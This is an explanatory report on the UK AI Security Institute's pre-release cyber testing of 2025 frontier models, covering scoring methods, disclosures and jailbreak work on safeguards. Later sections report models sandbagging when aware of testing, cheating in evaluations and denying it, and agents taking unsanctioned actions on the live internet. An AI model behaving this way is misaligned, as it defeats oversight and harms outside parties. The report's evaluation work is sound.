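# UK AI Security Institute Cyber Testing of 2025 Frontier Models Before Release

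## Who the institute is and how it tests a model before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It studies the risks of advanced AI, mostly by testing the most capable models, and runs some of those tests before release, while the developer can still make changes. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave AISI this early access. Among other things, AISI tested cyber capability, meaning how well a model can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and move through a computer network. A high score gives a government some idea of what an attacker with the model could attempt, but it does not by itself mean that the model will do harm, because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws first.

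### Status and powers

The government launched the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications. He listed cyberattacks among these risks, along with chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. The name change came with a new team on criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

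The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported having two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It now says it has over 100 technical staff. According to The Star's profile *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its staff came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but ministers are breaking up that department and moving responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published in July 2026, sets out the plan. By October, AISI and the Cabinet Office were issuing joint announcements, including the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), though AISI's website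 still named the old department.

AISI has no legal power over developers. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that the institute was not a regulator, would not label any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. That still holds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies. A developer may refuse to give AISI a model, and may release one regardless of what AISI has found.

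### From early access to release

AISI tests a model before release only if the developer makes an early version available and AISI chooses to test it. In 2024 AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, did not have the capacity to test every released model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute gets early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

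AISI and the developer then agree on how long AISI has for testing, which variants of the model it may use and what the developer will tell it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year of work, describes what the institute wants. It asks for both the version meant for the public and a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It also asks to talk to the developer's own testers, to see their internal results, and for a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests, since a company that holds the questions could train on them.

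These are requests, so every result raises the question of whether the developer granted them for that model. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that, at least for safeguard work, Anthropic and OpenAI both shared non-public tools and details of their protections.

AISI usually has little time to test a model, so it designs its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. It starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up. If these show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one or two weeks working by hand, examining individual successes and failures and devising new attacks. For the largest jumps, AISI can bring in full teams of outside experts or run trials with human volunteers, which takes several weeks. AISI called this scheme a work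 in progress, so not every model in 2025 may have gone through all of it. It was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, which would allow more time, but the results might not hold for the released model.

AISI runs two easily confused kinds of test in that window. A capability test measures the most a model can do. Refusals would lower the result, so testers reduce or remove them. eWeek reported, for example, that in cyber tests in July 2026 AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking requests, to measure maximum ability. Ordinary customers would have faced those filters, so such a score can overstate what the public product will do for a would-be attacker.

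A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections against misuse work. Testers try to get harmful help from the model with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat its refusals, and record how often they succeed. A model's safeguards can be weak or strong regardless of how well it can hack, so if a developer discloses only that AISI tested its "cyber safeguards", readers can't infer the model's hacking ability.

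AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release. The developer then decides what to change, whether to delay, and what to include in its system card, the document describing its safety tests of the model. AISI can also publish results, but from the start, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it committed to releasing only some of them and keeping details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. The public may therefore learn that a test took place but not the result.

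### Flags, ranges and budgets

Most of AISI's cyber scores come from capture-the-flag tasks. Each is a self-contained puzzle on an isolated computer system. The model has to break in or work its way through the system to retrieve a hidden "flag", usually a random string of text. Grading is automatic and depends only on whether the model submits the right string.

AISI set out its full difficulty scale in a 2024 technical report written with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On this scale, a "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert is a veteran. Two further levels represent the skills of nation states, but the 2024 test had no tasks for them. Forging a security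 certificate for a fake website counted as non-expert work. Poisoning a DNS cache, so that people who look up one address land on another, counted as apprentice work in network operations.

Reviewers assigned these levels by judgement. For the public tasks, they also used data on how human competitors had performed. The two institutes warned that the tasks might not resemble what people at each level do, so a model that solves "apprentice level" tasks cannot necessarily do an apprentice's job.

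A puzzle of this kind also tests one or a few skills at a time, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test models under more realistic conditions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (Mythos Preview is a 2026 Anthropic model) describes a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can count the steps completed, so they can measure a model's progress even if it doesn't finish. But the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so success there is evidence only about weakly defended networks.

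The score also depends on the token budget. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the budget caps how much text the model may process in an attempt, including its own reasoning and the output of the tools it runs. A larger budget lets the model try more approaches that fail before the attempt ends. The AI Security Institute has allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on non-expert and apprentice puzzles, 50 million on practitioner and expert ones, and 100 million on ranges. On the ranges, models kept making progress as the budget grew. A model that fails at 2.5 million tokens may succeed at 50 million, so a score is hard to interpret without its budget.

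The number of attempts can matter even more. Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10%. Its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, over ten attempts and 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, over thirty, though the model itself is no better. The 96% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try thirty times unnoticed, and the 10% for one who would be caught after a single failure. Nobody can rank two models when one developer reports single attempts and another reports the best of thirty.

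AISI's own publications report success over repeated attempts differently. Its 2026 charts show average success over five or ten runs, whereas the 2024 report gives pass@10 for the British tasks. Comparing these figures directly would understate progress.

### The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after receiving the two institutes' findings. The institutes published those findings on 19 November in the technical report and in a summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Together, the two documents give task counts, attempts, tools and comparison models, so they are a useful standard for assessing the 2025 disclosures.

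The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. AISI withheld its biology findings. The institutes compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They had tuned their set-up to the Claude models and cautioned against treating the results as a ranking.

In the cyber part, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model reasoned in text and proposed a command, which the software ran in a sealed environment before adding the output to the next prompt. The tools included a command line, Python and a program for taking compiled software apart. Staff first ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks and fixed whatever was holding the model back. Some faults, including a Python tool that kept timing out, surfaced only after the full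 run. Fixing them improved the scores, which shows that a low score can result from faults in the test setup.

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions, and allowed ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5%) at least once, while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes judged this difference to be within measurement error.

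The average success rate per attempt was 26.5%. If every challenge had the same chance of being solved, the model would have solved about 95% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 32.5%, because it solved eight challenges every time, five some of the time and 27 never. The pass@k formula applies to a single task with a known chance of success, so the average over a whole test cannot be used in its place. Extra messages also helped this model little, as halving the limit to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%.

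AISI ran 47 tasks of its own choosing, 15 from a public competition and 32 that its staff and outside experts had written privately. Private tasks are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. The main results, all pass@10, were these:

| AISI tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-expert tasks (29) | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| All apprentice tasks (14) | 36% | 29% | 0% |
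| Non-expert network operations (18) | 72% | 61% | 28% |

The apprentice-level result, which supplied the British headline in the summary, again rests on a difference of one task: the new model solved five and its predecessor four. The summary also didn't mention that the 36% figure allowed ten attempts, so someone who read only that page could mistake it for the model's ordinary success rate. The gain was clearer in exploiting known kinds of weakness at non-expert level, where the new model solved 82% of 17 tasks and its predecessor solved 59%. No model solved any of the three tasks at practitioner level or above.

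AISI then had testers give hints or edit the model's steps on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On a hard task with three vulnerabilities, the model consistently found two but showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic flaw at the core of the task, even with more hints. On an easier task, it could not write a working attack even after testers gave it the right strategy and skeleton code. These results are arguably more informative than the percentages for a government that wants to know what a novice with an AI assistant could do, though they come from only three tasks.

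The safeguard results were less reassuring. The US institute bypassed the model's safeguards in most cases using public jailbreaks, and UK AISI, which also used private ones, could routinely do the same. Both institutes declined to judge from their tests whether the model should be released. They expected that users with more time would draw more capability out of the model and bypass more of its safeguards than the testers had.

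## What the developers reported about the 2025 tests

The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet included AISI's cyber scores and the number of tasks and attempts, but the system cards for the seven releases below contain no AISI cyber scores. For three of the seven, the developer reported that AISI had tested cyber capability before release. For two, Anthropic reported that there had been no government test. For the other two, the developer described AISI's work on other subjects but didn't mention cyber capability, so it is unclear whether AISI tested it.

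| Model | Card (2025) | AISI cyber test before release, according to the developer | AISI findings in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May | Yes | None |
| ChatGPT agent | July | Not mentioned | Biological safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | No | None |
| GPT-5 | August | Yes | Safeguards only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | Not mentioned | Alignment only |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October | No | None |
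| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | Yes | None on cyber |

### Anthropic's statements on government testing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, AISI and the US institute tested Opus 4 before release, independently assessing catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from the model's ability to act autonomously. The card's account of this testing is two short paragraphs long and gives no task count, score or verdict. It names only Opus 4, so it doesn't show that either institute tested Sonnet 4.

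Anthropic was also to give both institutes a lightly redacted copy of its capabilities report, its internal summary of its own tests for company leadership. Anthropic counted third-party assessments among the evidence for its decision on how strictly to protect the new models. AISI's cyber findings may therefore have influenced that decision, but readers cannot tell how much, or whether the findings were reassuring.

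In August, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 without new government tests because it considered the improvements incremental. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for that model refers readers to the outside assessments of Opus 4, which it describes as still relevant. Relying on those assessments spares the testers some work, and the two models scored similarly on Anthropic's own tests. But the Opus 4 system card from May contains none of the findings from those assessments.

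Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's protections to a series of AI Safety Levels. According to the addendum, the policy had no formal cyber threshold at any level, so no cyber score, whether from AISI or Anthropic, would have obliged the company to tighten its protections. Anthropic put Opus 4 on the stricter level 3 because it could not rule out that the model would help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

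Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October, had no government test either, because Anthropic did not consider this small model a frontier model. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November, Anthropic reported government testing that covered cyber capability but gave no findings, as it had in May.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes figures from AISI, but they concern alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI received an early snapshot of the model on 22 September, and the card is dated the same month, so there were at most eight days before release. In AISI's artificial scenarios, the model remarked unprompted 16.6% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. It also acted to preserve itself less often than either. Anthropic reproduced this summary in AISI's own words, so a tight schedule does not by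 itself keep AISI's findings out of a system card. Anthropic has not explained why the cyber findings on Opus 4 were left out, though AISI's policy of publishing selectively may be part of the reason.

The alignment findings also matter for cyber scores, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tested the same model, found evidence that it did so when clues in the text suggested that a high score would lead to the removal of its abilities. Anthropic found no awareness of testing when it reviewed transcripts from its own capability tests, though it described that review as small.

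### Anthropic's own cyber scores

Anthropic did publish the results of its own cyber tests. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it used capture-the-flag tasks, some public and some built with outside experts. It scored the models by pass@30, so each model had 30 attempts at every task.

| Type of task | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
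| Exploiting software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering (analysing compiled programs) | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Cybench (overlaps with the rows above) | 22 of 39 | 22 of 39 |

Across the first five rows, Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy tasks, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. Anthropic roughly estimates that an easy task takes a person less than an hour and a half, and a medium one up to four hours. Opus 4 had 30 attempts at each task, so its failures are more informative than its successes. It probably had less than a one in ten chance per attempt on the tasks it failed, but a task it solved may be one it can do every time or one it solved by luck.

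Part of Opus 4's large apparent gain on Cybench since 2024 comes from having more attempts. It had thirty attempts at each challenge, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ten when it solved 13 of 40 challenges in the US institute's 2024 test.

Anthropic considered the network tasks the better indicator of catastrophic risk, and Opus 4 was the first Claude model to solve one without help. The company also tested Opus 4 on three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines, using a harness, software that turns the model's high-level plans into concrete attack steps. It reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these ranges. Anthropic concluded that neither new model had catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.

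Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, again with 30 attempts. These results are hard to reconcile with those from May. Opus 4 solved 22 challenges then, and reducing the set from 40 to 35 could remove at most five of them, so it should have solved at least 17 in August. Chance or a change in the set-up could explain the difference, but if so, the newer model's lead of two challenges means very little.

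Sonnet 4.5 improved more clearly, solving more than 80% of 37 Cybench challenges within 30 attempts, roughly 20 percentage points above earlier models. It also did best of the Claude models tested on 23 harder private challenges developed by Anthropic and the security company Irregular, though it solved almost none at the expert level. On the ranges, it worked without the special harness and still matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure. It reached critical data that no earlier model had obtained in one simulated network of 30 machines, but no model obtained any critical data in five other ranges.

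Anthropic took those five failures as evidence of a critical gap in the model's ability to carry out an attack mostly on its own. It also warned that larger token budgets, better supporting software and repeated attempts might already draw out much more capability than its tests had measured. An outside body with time and full access could check this, so the lack of published AISI results is a greater loss.

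### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), AISI and CAISI had early access to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. Both institutes evaluated its cyber capabilities, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards. That part of the card reports only AISI's findings on safeguards and doesn't include either institute's conclusions about the model's cyber capabilities.

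The card's cyber scores come from OpenAI and a contractor. OpenAI judged that no GPT-5 model reached the "High" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe dangers. On more than 100 public capture-the-flag tasks, scored as pass@12, the new models did about as well as earlier ones. OpenAI also ran five simulated network scenarios 30 times each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the easier scenarios twice, possibly because it tended to work longer before stopping.

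Two successes in 30 runs is a success rate of about 7% per attempt. By the pass@k formula, the same performance gives a success rate of about 56% over twelve attempts, which sounds much more alarming. A score of zero can also be misleading. ChatGPT agent, the July product that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user, failed the same scenario in all 16 runs reported at its release, but succeeded once when OpenAI ran it 30 times for the GPT-5 card.

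The contractor was Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Its testers gave gpt-5-thinking up to 50 steps per challenge and several tries at each. The model solved 25 of 36 challenges (69%): 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rates were lower, at 51% for evading detection, 49% for simulated network attacks and 35% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so "solved" evidently includes challenges that the model completed in only some of its tries.

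GPT-5 did better than o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model. In a network that o3 had failed to crack, GPT-5 worked out from log files how two machines identified themselves to each other, then impersonated one of them. Pattern Labs nevertheless expected GPT-5 to be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes runs in which the model found the right approach and then dropped it, sometimes because it doubted the approach would work. This suggests that unreliability, as well as missing knowledge, held the model back. A better set-up or a modest improvement in the next model might fix the unreliability.

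These results are useful, but they can't replace AISI's. OpenAI commissioned the work from Irregular, which used its own challenges. Irregular also helped Anthropic build its private challenges, so the outside cyber evidence in both developers' cards depends largely on one firm's idea of what to test.

### AISI's work on biological safeguards

AISI's most fully described work with OpenAI in 2025 tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons, not the models' hacking ability. The testing began in May. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, describes a continuing collaboration that covered ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

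OpenAI used several layers of protection. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model, the monitor, checked whether the content was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban the accounts of users who kept making dangerous requests. AISI's testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the protections across many harmful requests.

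OpenAI gave AISI's safeguard testers much of the access AISI says it wants from developers. It gave them prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the monitor's written reasoning. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others one at a time. OpenAI did not say whether AISI had similar access for its cyber capability test of GPT-5.

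In each round of testing, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week. By the release of ChatGPT agent on 17 July, AISI had found seven universal attacks in four rounds, all of which also worked on early versions of the product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had patched all seven but had not yet given AISI the updated system for further tests. OpenAI had also supplied the specific queries AISI used in this work.

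By September, OpenAI had counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. These probably include some or all of the seven attacks. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, while others led it to fix how it enforced its rules or train its filters further.

The GPT-5 system card reports that AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, and that the monitor caught the resulting outputs. However, one method got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it on release day. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such a method would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned. That is plausible, but AISI worked with account bans switched off, so its tests did not show whether a ban would have come in time. OpenAI had separately tested its enforcement on two days of traffic from ChatGPT agent testers, and its staff reviewed and banned every active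 account. Those testers were not trying to evade enforcement for weeks, as a determined attacker might.

OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. AISI's special access let it find faults that outsiders would have struggled to find, so the number of faults overstates how exposed the product was. There are no success rates from before and after the work, only OpenAI's account of AISI's judgement.

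None of this can be extended to cyber misuse, because OpenAI had built the filter and the monitor for biology, where it treated both products as "High" capability as a precaution. They would not have covered a request for help with a break-in. The card's evidence on cyber misuse comes from Microsoft, whose testers found that GPT-5 typically refused explicit requests for working attack code, but that tailored attacks over several messages occasionally succeeded.

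### CAISI's findings on ChatGPT agent

In its September account, OpenAI also described a discovery by CAISI, in which AISI had no reported part. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT agent as a product, looking at whether an outsider could turn a user's agent against that user. This work did not test how well the model hacks or whether it refuses harmful requests.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how it was built, and later attacked the released version. Its team used ChatGPT agent to help find two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for misleading the agent, and the complete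 attack worked about half the time.

CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is the most concrete government finding on cybersecurity that the two companies described in these documents, and it came from the American institute's work on a product already in use.

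## What the institute itself reported about cyber skill

AISI published its first broad account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after all seven releases discussed above. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Its cyber section gives success rates by difficulty level, but the text does not name any models or separate pre-release tests from post-release ones. AISI says it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare models or developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as an accessible summary. In 2026, AISI published results for a few named 2025 models, mostly as comparisons for newer ones.

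### Results by difficulty level

The best models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at a task and averaged the results, so the 50% is a success rate per attempt. In the 2024 test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of apprentice tasks at least once in ten attempts, so its average rate per attempt was at most 36%. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, the gain since then was at least 14 percentage points.

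The 50% figure is for the best model AISI had tested. Readers can't tell which company made it. The analysis covers models released up to October 2025, so it excludes Claude Opus 4.5.

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. Solving one such task would be enough to qualify, and the text gives no success rate. AISI later wrote that no model could complete these tasks before April 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May, so the first model to succeed could have been an older one or an early version of Opus 4.

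Models did worse on a cyber range, a simulated network with nine flags. AISI reported results for the first three flags. Models increasingly found the easiest of these but seldom found the other two. The results are for each flag separately, so they don't show whether any model could have linked the stages into one attack.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and jailbreaks for requests outside biology were often much easier to find. OpenAI's work with AISI on biological safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how well the 2025 models resisted requests for help with hacking.

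### How fast task length grew

AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In early 2023, models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert under ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they did so on tasks that take more than an hour. The Trends Report gives roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for task length, so the real pace may have been faster.

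If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L(t) = L(0) × 2^(t/d)

A doubling time of eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, AISI internally estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year, for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which published the new estimate, describes it as an acceleration. Some of the difference may arise because the curve in the Trends Report starts earlier, in early 2023.

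The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also used results from METR, a research nonprofit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The human completion times are less certain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

In the same post, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The Trends Report's longer figure of "over an hour" is for 50% success, and a model that solves half of hour-long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. AISI did not say whether it tested Sonnet 4.5 before or after release.

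### Named models from 2025

Opus 4 and GPT-5 are among the models whose developers disclosed a government cyber test but not its result. The AI Security Institute (AISI) included both in a chart it published in April 2026 with its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The chart covers non-expert and apprentice tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4 had ten runs and GPT-5 had five. The accompanying text gives no figures for either model and no test dates, so the chart cannot establish what AISI told Anthropic or OpenAI before launch. AISI also published the chart 11 months after Opus 4's release and eight months after GPT-5's.

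A second chart shows progress on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range. It includes three models from late 2025: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI programming model. Each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and five of up to 100 million. The text doesn't give their averages, but they can't have exceeded 16 steps, because Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 and ranked second only to Mythos Preview.

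AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, allows a closer estimate for Opus 4.5. It tested GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further, reaching the same point as Opus 4.5. That suggests Opus 4.5 completed about 11 steps on average, or a third of the attack.

| Model | Date | Result on "The Last Ones", up to 100 million tokens |
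|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Probably about 11 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Finished in 2 of 10 runs, or 3 of 10 in a later AISI post |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Finished in 6 of 10 runs |

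AISI did not say when it ran the 2025 models on this range. Anthropic reported that government tests of Opus 4.5 before release covered cyber capability, but the range runs may have come later.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, less than seven months after Opus 4.5, and got about as far on this range. Attackers can download it, remove its refusals and run it where no company can watch. A full run of 100 million tokens is also cheap, at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 and $46 for GLM-5.2 by AISI's estimate.

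### Fuller disclosure in 2026

AISI's blog archive lists pre-release evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 from late 2024, but no 2025 post on the cyber skill of an individual named model. AISI still named models in its alignment work that year, publishing results in November for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5.

AISI described its test of the first version of Mythos Preview as pre-deployment. It reported that the model solved expert tasks 73% of the time, over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each, and was the first to finish the range "The Last Ones". The model failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems, but a newer version later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A score from an early version can thus be out of date within weeks, which is a reason for caution about any 2025 test that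 AISI ran on a snapshot.

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Earlier that month, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview, more than four points higher, so the gap of about three points between the two models is too small to rank them. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, unlike its 2025 cards, also included cyber findings from AISI.

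By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range than "The Last Ones", which contains a weak path for the model to find. The harder range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

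*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI tested an early version of the model from 10 to 13 November, before release, and considered the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", a higher level of cyber risk than "High". In August 2025, OpenAI had placed GPT-5 below "High". Results from 2025 are a useful baseline, but they badly understate what an attacker could get from a leading model now.

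### What can distort the scores

Limited token budgets probably lowered some of the 2025 scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models released through November 2025 far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens doubles it a little over four times, so the success rate can rise by about four times that amount without any change in the model.

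Older models made less use of the extra tokens because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. A small token budget therefore probably distorted the results for Opus 4 in May less than it would have for Opus 4.5 in November. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. The expense comes from repeating many tasks several times, so the price of one run was not the main obstacle.

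A model's success rate also depends on the software around it. The Trends Report says AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one leading model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. AISI had Sonnet 4.5 for at most eight days before release, so it could not have spent two weeks tuning its set-up to that model beforehand, though it could have reused improvements made for earlier models.

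A model could also hold back on purpose. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had not found any model doing this unprompted in its test runs. Apollo Research's evidence about Sonnet 4.5 suggests otherwise. AISI's detection methods also became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task, so its failure to find such behaviour is weak evidence that there was none.

Ranges, by contrast, overstate a model's skill, because "The Last Ones" has no active defenders. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy also had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Opus 4.5's failure to finish the easier range is therefore fairly good evidence of a limit on AI cyber skill in late 2025, at least at that budget.

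Cheating can also inflate a score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the task or breaks its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the task and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI used another AI model to search its cyber test records for such attempts, and considers the counts a minimum.

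All five models attempted to cheat without being told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done.

However, a model that tries to cheat does not necessarily succeed. AISI says that its staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised those scores. The five models in the study all date from 2026, so it gives no cheating rate for Opus 4, GPT-5 or Opus 4.5, and readers have to rely on AISI's manual review for those models.

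### The July 2026 incident

A week after the cheating study, AISI discovered that models in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

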